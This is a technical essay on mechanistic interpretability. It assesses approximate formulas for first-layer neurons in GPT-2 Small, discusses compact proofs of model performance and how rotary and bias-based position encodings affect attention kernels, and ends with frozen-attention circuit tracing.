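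Neuron 704, the one for Commonwealth English, also provides some informal evidence. According to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, the OpenWebText passages that activate it most are mainly price lists full of "£" symbols. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula, because two tokens with a pound sign are among the neuron's top 50, and a passage that repeats a strong token can score higher than British prose, where words like "the" and "of" dilute the British ones.

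The price-list activations come from the real neuron, whatever the current token was, and in that respect they go beyond the main test. They don't isolate the effect of the six heads, though, because a "£" at the current position may also raise the pre-activation through the direct term.

### A harder test on neuron 1710

Before the paper, Gibson had tried to predict the whole pre-activation of neuron 1710 in running text, with its real current tokens. This required a value for everything the contextual circuit leaves out, so Gibson calculated the direct terms for the current token and its position exactly, and treated each of the other six heads as if it attended only to the current token.

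The predicted curve followed the overall shape of the true one, but individual points were off by about 0.5 in either direction. The predictions of where the neuron fires mostly matched the model. Gibson wrote that this would not satisfy anyone who wanted a bound on the squared error.

This noise is twice the size of the steady topic signal of 0.25 in the earlier worked example. But a contextual signal lasts for many positions, so errors that change from one position to the next would average out. If the errors at 50 positions were independent, their average would typically be about 0.07. An error in a softmax denominator can last for the whole text, in which case averaging would not remove it.

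Gibson suspected that most of the error came from using token contributions calculated for "the" when other tokens were current, assuming the treatment of the other heads and the second LayerNorm was sound. That is a large assumption, because a head that attends to the previous few tokens, or to earlier copies of the current token, does not attend only to the current token.

How much the noise matters depends on how later layers use the neuron's output. A noisy approximation is nearly as good as the actual output if they average it over many positions, but it leaves out important information if they use the exact value at each position.

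### Outside the test

The main test is easier than predicting the whole pre-activation because the formula and the running model both have "the" as the current token. The good fit therefore shows that the formula works for the token it was built for. It doesn't show whether a formula recalculated for another current token would fit as well, or how much accuracy one loses by using the lists for "the" with that token.

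The test also leaves out the other six heads and the direct term, and the figures don't show how much of a neuron's variation comes from the six heads it includes. If those heads accounted for 20 per cent of the variance of the pre-activation, for example, independently of the rest, then explaining 86 per cent of their share would explain only 17 per cent of the total. The real share would be easy to measure, and is probably higher for the context-sensitive neurons than for most others.

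Because of GELU, the error in a neuron's output depends on the true pre-activation as well as on the error in the pre-activation. Overestimating the pre-activation by 0.5 changes the output by about 0.01 if the true value is −3, by 0.35 if it is 0, and by 0.53 if it is 2. On random web text, a neuron for a rare topic is probably in the range where errors hardly affect the output at most positions. An FVU for the pre-activation weights those positions the same as the few where the neuron is active.

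The figures cover only neurons chosen because the formula gives them large token contributions. A neuron whose strong tokens share a topic has an advantage, because those tokens tend to appear together and produce large differences between texts. Size alone gives no advantage, since doubling a neuron's input weights doubles both the signal and the error. If a neuron's strong tokens are unrelated, the differences between texts are probably smaller, and the same attention errors would be a larger share of them. The median FVU over all 3,072 neurons is therefore likely to be higher than 0.14, and the sample may omit some neurons that respond strongly to context.

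The figures also don't measure the effect on the model's predictions. The formula can predict a neuron's input accurately even if that neuron has almost no influence on the next word.

### A fuller test

OpenWebText is mostly web prose, so a single median over it can hide a bad fit on rarer material. A better test would keep the calibration text fixed and report separate results for code, verse, legal documents and languages other than English, along with the spread across neurons. It would then use the same texts with perhaps ten common current tokens and some random ones, once with the lists for "the" and once with lists calculated for each token.

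The headline figures are little help in finding where the error comes from. Suppose the constant denominators make the contributions of all six heads 25 per cent too large in half the texts and 25 per cent too small in the other half, where 25 per cent is the earlier estimate for the worst heads. If the true contributions average zero over all texts, this adds 0.06 to the FVU, less than half of the median. If their average is one standard deviation from zero, it adds 0.125, nearly all of the median.

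A more direct way is to restore the exact quantities one at a time:

| Approximation | Exact quantity to restore | Where it probably fails most |
|---|---|---|
| Keys split into two parts | True attention scores | Rare tokens and the first position |
| Values moved to the current position | Values at each token's own position | A constant shift in all texts |
| Estimated LayerNorm scale | True scale before the MLP | Texts where the other heads' output is unusual |
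| One median kernel | Six separate kernels | Just after a change of subject |
| Constant denominators | Each text's own denominators | Code and texts with unusual stop-word density |
| Lists for "the" | Lists for the actual current token | Tokens that already occurred nearby |

This would be worth doing in both directions, by removing one approximation at a time from the full formula and by adding one at a time to the exact calculation, because errors can cancel. If one approximation understates rare tokens by 15 per cent and another overstates the head's whole output by 15 per cent, removing either one makes the prediction for rare tokens worse.

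Simpler formulas would provide a baseline, such as one that sets every content factor to 1 or one that replaces the kernel with a plain average over the last 50 tokens. If such a formula also reached a correlation of 0.94, this would mostly be because any average of recent words tracks the topic, and the detailed treatment of attention would have added little.

Neurons that depend on a few tokens need a separate test, because errors in the attention weights have little chance to average out. *Positional kernels of attention heads* describes neuron 1121 as a bracket matcher, to which tokens containing an opening bracket contribute +1 and those containing a closing bracket contribute −1. If these values are taken literally and the kernel decays over 50 tokens, an opening bracket just before the current token adds only 0.02 to the pre-activation. Testing sentences with and without a bracket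 would show whether the six heads give this neuron a usable signal.

The last part of the test would replace the six heads' true contribution to each selected neuron with the predicted contribution at every position, leaving the heads' output to the rest of the model unchanged. One would then run the rest of the model and measure its loss, the average error of its next-token predictions. Interpreting the result also requires the loss when each true contribution is instead replaced by its average over many texts, which removes all information about the context.

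For example, suppose the loss is 3.30 in the original model, 3.34 with averages and 3.31 with predictions (these numbers are made up). The formula has then preserved three quarters of what the six heads contribute through these neurons. It would be best to replace all the selected neurons at once, because replacing a single neuron may hardly change the loss, and the effects of neurons 300 and 704 may partly cancel.

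Much of this checking would need little computing time. A public notebook contains the code for the results in the post *Positional kernels of attention heads*. The rewritten version of that post gives neither a correlation nor a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, so the accuracy figures rest on Gibson's own runs.

### Average fit and proved bounds

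Even a much larger test would measure the fit only on the texts it includes. A stricter standard is to prove how well a model performs over all its possible inputs, using an interpretation of its weights to keep the proof short. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, including Gibson, tried this on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

The main task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 151 models, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, LayerNorm or biases. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to.

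Gross and colleagues, like Gibson, split the attention scores into a token part and a positional part. Setting the positional part to zero left their models' accuracy practically unchanged.

Researchers usually check an interpretation by ablating whatever it doesn't explain, for example by replacing it with an average, and seeing whether the model still works. Gross and colleagues instead assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would harm the model most. If the model still gets an input right under that assumption, their proof can count that input as correct.

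The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues show that a shorter proof, which uses the structure of attention, need only check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the attended number.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
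|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full interpretation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee gets weaker. A few of the short proofs guarantee an accuracy of less than a thousandth of a per cent. Gross and colleagues attribute the weak guarantees to small errors that compound. The table of attention scores between numbers follows one simple pattern almost exactly, with its largest singular value about 620 times the second largest. But when they simplified each matrix behind this table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

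The contextual circuit would have the same problem sooner. It chains six approximations, and in the earlier example the first alone had a worst-case error of 0.5, as large as the noise in the test on neuron 1710. Treating the denominators as constant is worse still, because for some repetitive texts the prediction falls outside the range of values the heads can produce. Any useful bound would have to exclude such texts or show that they are rare. Rarity is easy to define for the small transformers, where every sequence of four numbers is equally likely, but the distribution of ordinary English has no comparable definition.

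*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity. The contextual circuit would score well on simplicity. Its average fit is also good, but there is no useful guarantee of its accuracy.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for the typical case. Gibson's argument is already close to this, since it assumes that errors in the attention weights average out. One could test this assumption by measuring how strongly the errors correlate with the tokens' effects for each selected neuron.

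## Neurons fed by heads that attend to nearby or repeated tokens

The contextual circuit covers six of the twelve first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small. The other six feed the same neurons, and some neurons depend mainly on them. Gibson sorted these heads by their positional kernels and content factors:

| Heads | Attend mainly to | What a formula has to record |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 7 | About the last five tokens | Which tokens these are, and their order |
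| 1 | Nearby copies of the current token | Where the recent copies are |
| 5 | Copies of the current token at any distance | Where all the copies are |
| 11 | Nearly every position so far | Unclear |

The groups overlap a little. Head 10 belongs to the contextual circuit, but about a quarter of its attention goes to nearby copies of the current token.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* supports the label for head 5, since nine of ten features for that head indicated duplicate tokens. But the top six features for head 1 are all variants of the word "of". This may still be compatible with a duplicate-token label, because such a head attends to the current position when a word has no earlier copy, so its output always depends on the current token. An autoencoder could record this as a feature for a single word.

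### Why the denominator cannot be constant

Heads 3, 4 and 7 average over too few tokens to have a steady softmax denominator. Heads 1 and 5 also lack one, because their content factors are far too unequal.

Kamoda and colleagues calculated the part of head 1's attention score that depends only on the two tokens. In a sample of the vocabulary, it ranged from −47 to 127 and was highest when the two tokens were identical. The model divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so if this part is 100 higher for a copy than for another token, the copy's content factor is about 270,000 times larger.

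An earlier copy of the current token can nearly double the denominator. Suppose a head has a uniform kernel, and the content factor is 50,000 for the current token and any copies of it, and 1 for every other token. At position 500, with no earlier copy, the denominator is about 101 and the current position gets 99 per cent of the attention. With one earlier copy, the denominator is about 201 and the two positions get just under half each. If the denominator were kept at 101, the formula would give each of them 99 per cent, for a total of 198 per cent, although a head's attention must sum to 100 per cent.

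### A formula for repeated tokens

The same extreme content factors make a different simplification possible. Suppose that all of the head's attention goes to copies of the current token $t$, at positions $i_1,\dots,i_m$, where the last of these is the current position $n$. The copies have the same content factor, so it cancels in the softmax. The attention weights are then the kernel weights at those positions, rescaled to sum to 1:

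$$\alpha_k=\frac{\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,i_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}\mathrm{pos}^h_{n,i_l}}$$

Every vector that the head attends to contains the same token embedding. Only the position embeddings differ, so the head's output is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\,\frac{E[t]+P[i_k]}{\sigma(t,i_k)}\,W^h_{OV}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sigma(t)}\left[E[t]+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\,P[i_k]\right]W^h_{OV}$$

This step assumes that the LayerNorm scale depends on the token but hardly on its position. Gibson estimates it as $\sigma(t)=\sqrt{|E[t]|^2+3.35^2}\,/\sqrt{768}$, where 3.35 is the usual length of a position embedding.

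The first term in the brackets is the same whether the word has occurred once or ten times. Heads 1 and 5 therefore act as a second token embedding, with some information about positions added. This helps justify a shortcut in Gibson's test on neuron 1710, which treated both heads as if they attended only to the current token. The shortcut gets only the positional part of their output wrong.

The assumption that all attention goes to exact copies is an idealisation. In the calculations by Kamoda and colleagues, " Barack" ranks third for head 1 and fifth for head 5 when the current token is " Obama". Closely related words can therefore receive some attention, although a head can always attend to the current token instead.

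### How a neuron can detect a repeat

The effect of position $i$ on neuron $j$ through head 5 is $r_j(i)=P[i]\,W^5_{OV}\cdot w_j$. Gibson calculated this for every position and neuron, and examined the neurons whose vector of 1,024 values had a norm above 30, which he describes as a crude way to find interesting neurons. For these neurons, $r_j$ is nearly a straight line that crosses zero at about position 500.

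Suppose the line falls by 1 every 100 positions, and ignore the scale factors. A new word at position 500 then contributes 0. If the same word also occurred at position 200, where the line is at 3, equal attention to both copies gives 1.5, so the repeat raises the neuron's input. But a new word at position 100 contributes 4, which is more than the repeat, so head 5's contribution alone doesn't determine whether a word is new.

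The neuron must also correct for the current position, which the rest of the model's first layer can do. Gibson's main example is neuron 1168. In a plot of each head's contribution on a Bible passage, head 5 has the expected downward slope, and the other heads roughly cancel this slope.

To predict the combined effect, Gibson treats the heads other than 5 and 11 as attending only to the current position. For head 11 he uses the average over all positions so far, and he adds the direct effect of the current position embedding. He treats the LayerNorm before the MLP as linear because its scale stays fairly close to 1.2. Under these assumptions, the positional contributions to neuron 1168 for a word without earlier copies total about −0.2 after the first 200 tokens.

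Earlier copies change this total by

$$\frac{1}{S\,\sigma(t)}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\left[r_j(i_k)-r_j(n)\right]$$

where $S$ is the constant scale before the MLP. If head 5 attends equally to all copies and $r_j$ is a straight line, the change is proportional to the average distance back to the copies, with the current token counted as a copy at distance zero. By Gibson's estimate, an average distance of 100 tokens adds about 1.0. This gives the following predictions for neuron 1168:

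| Earlier copies | Average distance | Total positional contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.2 |
| One, 40 tokens back | 20 | 0.0 |
| One, 200 tokens back | 100 | 0.8 |
| Two, 100 and 200 tokens back | 100 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are the same, so the neuron can't count repeats from this signal. The signal is also somewhat weaker for rare words, because their longer embeddings increase $\sigma(t)$. Gibson concludes that the neuron will rarely activate in the first 100 tokens, where the copies can't be far enough apart.

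### How well the prediction fits

Gibson gives no correlation or FVU for neuron 1168, so the evidence is much weaker than for the contextual circuit. Besides the Bible plot, he looked at the passages on Neuronpedia that activate the neuron most. These passages tend to contain words that recur occasionally, such as a key term that appears once a paragraph. He did not examine how the token embeddings affect the neuron, or whether later layers use its output.

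The simple formula does not explain why very common words are absent from these passages. Gibson attributes their absence to their copies being too close together, but with equal attention to all copies, a word's contribution depends on the average distance to its copies rather than the distance to the nearest one. A word that occurs every ten tokens from the start of the text has an average distance of about 245 at position 500, so it should add about 2.5, more than any row in the table.

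Something else must therefore keep the neuron inactive on common words. Head 5's attention falls slightly with distance, which would help a little. The head also behaves differently on some very common tokens, including the full stop, the comma and "and", which it seems to group together. The token part of the pre-activation could also be strongly negative for common words. Comparing the real attention weights with equal ones would help distinguish these explanations.

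Neuron 1168 also shows how a common experiment could mislead researchers. If they replaced each head's output with its average over many texts at the same position, the positional contributions of most heads other than head 5 would remain. Only head 5, and perhaps head 1, would then seem to matter, although the neuron depends on the other heads to distinguish a repeated word from a new word near the start of the text.

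### Measuring distance with pairs of neurons

Head 1 attends only to nearby copies, which could allow a neuron to measure distance more precisely. Over short distances, the difference between two position embeddings is roughly the distance times the tangent vector to the curve of position embeddings. The tangent's direction changes along the text, so a single neuron can't measure distance this way at every position.

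*How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* proposes a solution in a toy model. It places "sentry points" along the curve and assigns a pair of neurons to each one. Both neurons in a pair activate when the position is near their sentry point, and the difference between their activations encodes the distance. If the activations are 3.4 and 2.6, the difference is 0.8, and an error that raises both by 0.5 leaves it unchanged. The post compares this to twisted-pair cables, in which noise common to both wires cancels.

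The construction fails if the curve comes close to crossing itself, and it can be noisy where one sentry point takes over from the next. The post suggests that GPT-2 uses a similar mechanism but does not test this on the model. If GPT-2 does, formulas for single neurons could hide the mechanism, because each neuron in a pair would look like a detector for one stretch of positions and the distance would appear only in a comparison of the two.

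### Joining pieces of words

Heads 3, 4 and 7 seem to help with detokenization, in which early layers combine pieces of words into representations of whole words. For example, GPT-2 splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens", and the second piece means little without the first.

Kamoda and colleagues found signs of this in the weights alone. They fixed the current token and ranked all 50,257 possible earlier tokens by the score that depends only on the two tokens. For "iens", " sap" came first in heads 4 and 7, and "Al", as in "Aliens", came second in head 7. For "yo", "Tok" came first in heads 3 and 7. The same heads also link whole words that form a name, such as " North" and " Korea".

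They then compared these scores with the frequencies of two-token sequences in OpenWebText. For each current token, they measured how well the score identifies the tokens that often come before that token, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88, while heads 4 and 3 reached 0.69 and 0.63. Heads 1 and 5 were below chance, at 0.40 and 0.29, which makes sense for heads that prefer copies, since a word rarely follows itself.

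Heads 11 and 6 scored 0.81 and 0.79, higher than heads 3 and 4, but the score ignores position, so a higher score doesn't mean that a head is better at joining pieces of words. To do that, a head also needs a kernel that favours the nearest tokens. With a uniform kernel over 500 positions, a previous token whose content factor is 100 times that of every other token gets only about 17 per cent of the attention.

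Kamoda and colleagues analyse attention, not neurons. Attention from "iens" to " sap" brings information about " sap" to the position of "iens", but their results don't show which neurons use it, or how the model stops joining tokens when the current token is already a complete word.

### A formula for short sequences

For heads 3, 4 and 7, one can calculate the denominator from the few tokens that receive most of the attention. Write $t_0$ for the current token, $t_1$ for the previous one and so on, $p^h_k$ for the kernel weight $k$ positions back, and $f^h(t_k\mid t_0)$ for the content factor of $t_k$ when $t_0$ is current. With a window of five tokens, head $h$ contributes

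$$\frac{1}{S}\;\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{4}p^h_k\,f^h(t_k\mid t_0)\,v^h_j(t_k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{4}p^h_k\,f^h(t_k\mid t_0)}$$

where $v^h_j(t_k)$ is the amount that the head passes to neuron $j$ per unit of attention to $t_k$. This is Gibson's approximate attention pattern with the distant positions left out. The softmax needs no calibration text, because the window contains all the tokens in the denominator, and the same weights $p^h_k$ work at most positions.

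For example, take one head and a window of two tokens, with "iens" as the current token. Its kernel weight is 0.6, its content factor is 1 and its value for some neuron is −1. The previous token has a kernel weight of 0.4. (The numbers are made up, and $S$ is 1.)

| Previous token | Content factor | Value | Attention to it | Contribution | With the denominator fixed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
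| " sap" | 30 | 4 | 95% | 3.8 | 59 |
| "Al" | 20 | −2 | 93% | −1.9 | −21 |
| " the" | 0.5 | 0 | 25% | −0.75 | −0.75 |

For " sap", the denominator is $0.4\times30+0.6\times1=12.6$, and the contribution is $(12\times4-0.6)/12.6$, or about 3.8. The last column uses the denominator for " the" in every row, so its predicted contribution for " sap" is 59, although a weighted average of the two values cannot exceed 4.

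The effect of " sap" also depends on the current token, because its content factor would be different before another word. A single list of token contributions can't represent this dependence. Listing every sequence is impractical, since there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible sequences of five tokens. It is more realistic to search the 2.5 billion token pairs for those that most raise or lower a given neuron, then check the longer sequences that contain them.

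This formula covers only the attention heads' part. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports experiments on twelve language models in which a few heads in Layer 1 carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of a word. The Layer 1 MLP then combines this signal with the last piece's embedding. The heads and the MLP play the same roles for words of two to six pieces, with any positions in between relaying the signal. If the signal in GPT-2 Small is also weak, a small error in the formula could change whether a neuron activates.

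### Neurons that still lack a usable formula

Neurons that respond mainly to the current token are easy to describe because the direct term and the token parts of heads 1 and 5 give each token a nearly fixed number. Neurons that respond to pairs or short sequences are harder. The window formula applies to them in principle, but apparently no one has published a test of it against the running model. Gibson suggests looking for known pairs among the largest token-to-token scores of heads 3, 4 and 7, but leaves open how large a score must be for the model to detect a pair.

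Neurons that depend strongly on head 11 also lack a formula. Gibson listed the head's role as uncertain, although he noted that it behaves much like the slowly decaying heads. Its broad attention should help stabilise the denominator, but its high score for common token pairs suggests that the content factors differ a lot between tokens, which could make the denominator less stable. If the denominator is stable, one could add head 11 to the contextual circuit as a second weighted sum with its own kernel and token list.

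Other neurons take input from several kinds of head. The heads' contributions add up before GELU, so a combined formula can add their terms, but every term must be calculated for the same current token. For example, a neuron might respond to "iens" after " sap", and more strongly in a text about biology. Approximating it would require recalculating its token list for the contextual circuit with "iens" as the current token.

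Examining each part separately may also reveal little about such a neuron. Suppose its bias is −1.8, the word pair adds 1.5 and the biological context adds 0.5. With only the pair or only the context, the pre-activation is negative. With both, it is 0.2, so an error of just over 0.2 in either part could give it the wrong sign.

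## Deeper layers and other ways of encoding position

The formulas so far assume that position enters as a vector added to each token embedding and that no earlier layer has mixed information across tokens. Both are true of GPT-2's first layer, but most newer language models encode position differently, and nearly all of a model's neurons are in later layers.

### Position as a bias on the score

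The schemes in T5 and ALiBi make the derivation easier, because position enters only as a distance-dependent bias on each attention score. The T5 models learn their biases in training, while the designers of an ALiBi model fix the slope of its penalty in advance. If $b(n-i)$ is the bias and the query includes the usual scaling, the exponentiated score in both schemes is

$$e^{\,q_n\cdot k_i+b(n-i)}=e^{\,b(n-i)}\times e^{\,q_n\cdot k_i}$$

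The first factor depends only on distance, and in the first layer the second depends only on the two tokens. The softmax of the biases is therefore the positional kernel, and it is the same for every current token. As Gibson points out, LayerNorm needs no approximation, because there is no position embedding to change the length of the vectors. The value vectors contain no position either, so treating every token as if it were at the current position causes no error.

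Under ALiBi, every kernel is an exponential decay. A slope of 0.02 per token matches the kernels that GPT-2's slowly decaying heads had to learn. A slope of 0.5 gives an effective token count of only about 4, too low for a steady softmax denominator. Heads with very different slopes can't share one kernel, so each would need its own weighted sum.

A model with no position encoding is even simpler, because every first-layer kernel is uniform. But in all these models the denominators vary from text to text, so the formula still needs a calibration text.

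### Rotary embeddings

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) are harder to handle, and they are now the dominant scheme. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use them. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own frequency. In the dot product of a query and a key, the absolute positions cancel and only the distance $d=n-i$ remains:

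$$s_{n,i}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{k=1}^{D/2}a_k(t_n,t_i)\,\cos\!\big(\omega_k d+\varphi_k(t_n,t_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries in the query, $\omega_k$ is the frequency of pair $k$ in radians per token, $a_k$ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and $\varphi_k$ is the angle between the arrows before rotation. In the first layer, $a_k$ and $\varphi_k$ depend only on the two tokens, so one can calculate every score exactly from the weights. But the score doesn't split into a token part and a distance part, because the tokens determine the phase and size of each cosine.

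A positional kernel requires that replacing one attended token with another multiplies the exponentiated score by the same factor at every distance. Two frequencies are enough to break this rule. In a made-up example, a head has one pair that turns 1 radian per token and another that turns 0.01. For some current token, token A scores $\cos d+2\cos(0.01d)$ and token B scores $-\cos d+\cos(0.01d)$. The table gives A's exponentiated score divided by B's at the same distance.

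| Distance | With both pairs | With the slow pair only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 18.5 | 2.71 |
| 47 | 0.34 | 2.44 |
| 50 | 16.6 | 2.41 |

With both pairs, the head attends more to B at a distance of 3 and much more to A at a distance of 6. A kernel multiplied by a content factor would give the same ratio in every row. With only the slow pair, the ratio changes by about 11 per cent over 50 tokens, so an approximate kernel would work.

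*Decoupling the "What" and "Where"* proposes a replacement for RoPE that separates content from position. Removing the token-dependent phases would not produce a single kernel as long as the sizes $a_k$ depend on the tokens, because different tokens would still give different weights to the fast and slow cosines.

Gibson describes a similar problem, in which a head favours one token at even positions and another at odd ones. The same head might attend to copies of the current token at some positions and act as an induction head at others, attending to whatever came after an earlier copy of the current token. Interpretability researchers usually assume they can describe a head's function without mentioning position, and such a head would violate this assumption. After a preliminary look at Pythia, a family of open models that use RoPE, Gibson could not rule this out. He reports no measurements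 and leaves RoPE out of his analysis.

Pythia should be one of the easier cases because it rotates only a quarter of each query and key. The other three quarters contribute an exact content factor, so position and content mix only in the rotated quarter.

### When an approximate kernel exists

To see when a kernel is a good approximation, write the key of each token $u$ as the average key $\bar k$ plus a difference $\delta(u)$. If $R_d$ stands for the rotation at distance $d$, the score for a fixed query $q$ is

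$$s(u,d)=q\cdot R_d\,\bar k+q\cdot R_d\,\delta(u)$$

with the scaling again absorbed into $q$. The first term is the same for every attended token, so it can serve as the positional score. The second term gives each token a fixed content factor only if it hardly changes with distance. This happens when tokens differ from one another mainly in the slowly turning pairs.

Many dimension pairs rotate slowly enough for this. With the standard RoPE settings, the frequencies run from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000, and half of them are below 0.01. Llama 3 uses a larger base (500,000 instead of 10,000), which puts about 65 per cent of the pairs below 0.01.

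In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured which frequencies a trained model uses. They ran Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged the length of each pair of coordinates in the queries and keys, which limits how much the pair can affect the score. The slowest-rotating pairs were by far the longest at every layer, while the fast ones were used mostly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 of 16 stood out, and they describe both as positional heads, which attend by distance and ignore content. They found similar results for Llama 3.1 8B.

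So a kernel probably works for two kinds of RoPE head. A positional head has a sharp kernel and nearly equal content factors. A head that uses only slow pairs has a nearly uniform kernel over short distances, and its content factors may differ a lot. The head in the table above does both at once, with different tokens using the fast pair differently. Even the slow pairs eventually rotate, and Barbero and colleagues prove that heads can't rely on them over arbitrarily long texts. When they stopped rotating the slowest pairs, the performance of 2-billion-parameter models improved. The unrotated pairs contribute an exact content factor at any distance.

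Averaging over tokens also gives a kernel, but the average may hide how individual tokens behave. *Geometry without Position?* (2026), a study of vision models, derives a cosine-shaped kernel for RoPE this way. Barbero and colleagues prove that if queries and keys are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance. This is the case where $\bar k$ is zero in the split above, so the average curve is flat even if every token's score rises and falls with distance. *LLM Biases* (2026) uses a simplified form of RoPE to isolate the effect of position, but presents it as a convenient approximation, not as a description of trained models in general.

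*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) sorts the heads with little computation, using only the weights. It splits the score into its value at distance zero and the change that distance makes, then compares the size of the two parts in a single number, $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, distance has no effect and the kernel is uniform. A high $\rho$ means that a head can use position, though it may not do so on a given text. The measure doesn't extend to the neurons that the heads feed.

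### A linear formula without a kernel

Strictly speaking, a first-layer formula can do without a kernel. The contextual circuit is linear because its softmax denominators are constant. The kernel only makes it compact. For a RoPE model that runs attention before the MLP, as GPT-2 does, one could keep the exact exponentiated scores and write

$$Z_j(n)\approx\frac{1}{\hat S}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_h\frac{e^{\,s^h(t_n,t_i,\,n-i)}}{c_h}\,v^h_j(t_i)$$

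where $c_h$ is now a typical value of the sum of exponentiated scores. Each token then has a curve of contributions over distance instead of a single number. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 200 tokens, that makes 10 million numbers per neuron, although many of the curves may have a similar shape. The formula is only useful if the denominators are stable, which someone would have to measure for each head.

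The method needs one more adjustment for Pythia, because each Pythia layer feeds the same input to its attention heads and its MLP in parallel (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*). First-layer neurons therefore receive nothing from attention, and their pre-activations depend only on the current token. Second-layer neurons are the first to receive attention output. The first MLP has by then added a fixed vector for the current token, so their pre-activations have the same form as those in GPT-2's first layer, with a modified token embedding in the direct term. The method should therefore work one layer higher in Pythia than in GPT-2.

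### Why deeper neurons resist a formula in token embeddings

In GPT-2, the token formula stops working at the second layer. The queries, keys and values there all depend on the outputs of first-layer neurons, so a token's content factor is no longer a fixed number. In every later layer, attention also depends on neurons whose inputs depended on earlier attention.

Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large (counting from 0) illustrates this. A team at an interpretability hackathon wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" before it produces the word that follows. Their prompt mentioned an apple and ended in "picked", and the model predicted " an" as the next token with 64 per cent probability. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" changed the prediction to " a".

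The team then ran the model on the lemon prompt while setting one component at a time to its value from the apple prompt. Replacing neuron 892's value alone recovered 50 per cent of the difference between the two predictions. Replacing the output of layer 31's entire MLP recovered 49 per cent, so the layer's other neurons contributed nothing overall. On about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, until " an" was always its top prediction.

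The neuron's effect on the output is easy to read from the weights. Its output vector has a much larger dot product with the embedding of " an" than with those of ordinary tokens, so activating the neuron raises the prediction of " an" almost directly. It is much harder to work out what activates the neuron. It has to activate when the next word is likely to begin with a vowel sound, which in the test prompt depends on the model retrieving "apple" from earlier in the text. Attention in layer 26 seems to do much of this retrieval. A token list would have to give "apple" one fixed contribution, but the word should matter only when the sentence makes it likely to come next. The team briefly investigated the neuron's inputs and could not conclude much.

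A full expansion is also infeasible because there are too many possible routes. In GPT-2 Large, information going from an embedding to a neuron in layer 31 can pass through one of 20 heads or skip attention in each of 32 layers. This gives $21^{32}$, or about $10^{42}$, routes through attention alone, and the 31 earlier MLPs add many more.

### Freezing one run of the model

The main alternative is to give up on a formula for every text and explain one text exactly, by holding the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales at the values recorded on it. Between one set of neurons and the next, the model then only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices. The pre-activation of neuron $j$ in layer $L$ at position $n$ is therefore

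$$z_j(n)=\beta+\sum_{i\le n}x_i\cdot g_i+\sum_{\ell<L}\;\sum_{i\le n}\;\sum_m a_{\ell,m}(i)\;W_{(\ell,m,i)\to(j,n)}$$

where $\beta$ collects the biases, $x_i$ is the embedding at position $i$, and $a_{\ell,m}(i)$ is the activation of neuron $m$ in layer $\ell$ at that position. The vector $g_i$ and the weights $W$ add up all the routes to neuron $j$ that don't pass through another neuron. There is no need to list these routes, because one backward pass through the frozen model computes all the sums at once.

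The equation is exact for the recorded text, but it explains a neuron in terms of earlier neurons, not tokens. For neuron 892 and a text of 20 tokens, the triple sum has about 3.2 million terms. One then has to explain the most important earlier neurons in the same way, and so on down to the embeddings.

The equation is also no longer exact if the text changes. Suppose "apple" has a value of 4 for some neuron and an exponentiated score of 3, while the other tokens have a value of 0 and exponentiated scores that add up to 1. "Apple" gets 75 per cent of the attention and contributes 3. If "apple" is replaced with "lemon", which has a value of −2 and an exponentiated score of 1, the frozen pattern predicts a contribution of −1.5. In the real model, "lemon" gets only half the attention and contributes −1.

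### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses frozen attention on a large scale. It replaces MLP neurons with learned features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from the residual stream at each layer. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the reproduced outputs of that layer and all later ones. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active on each token.

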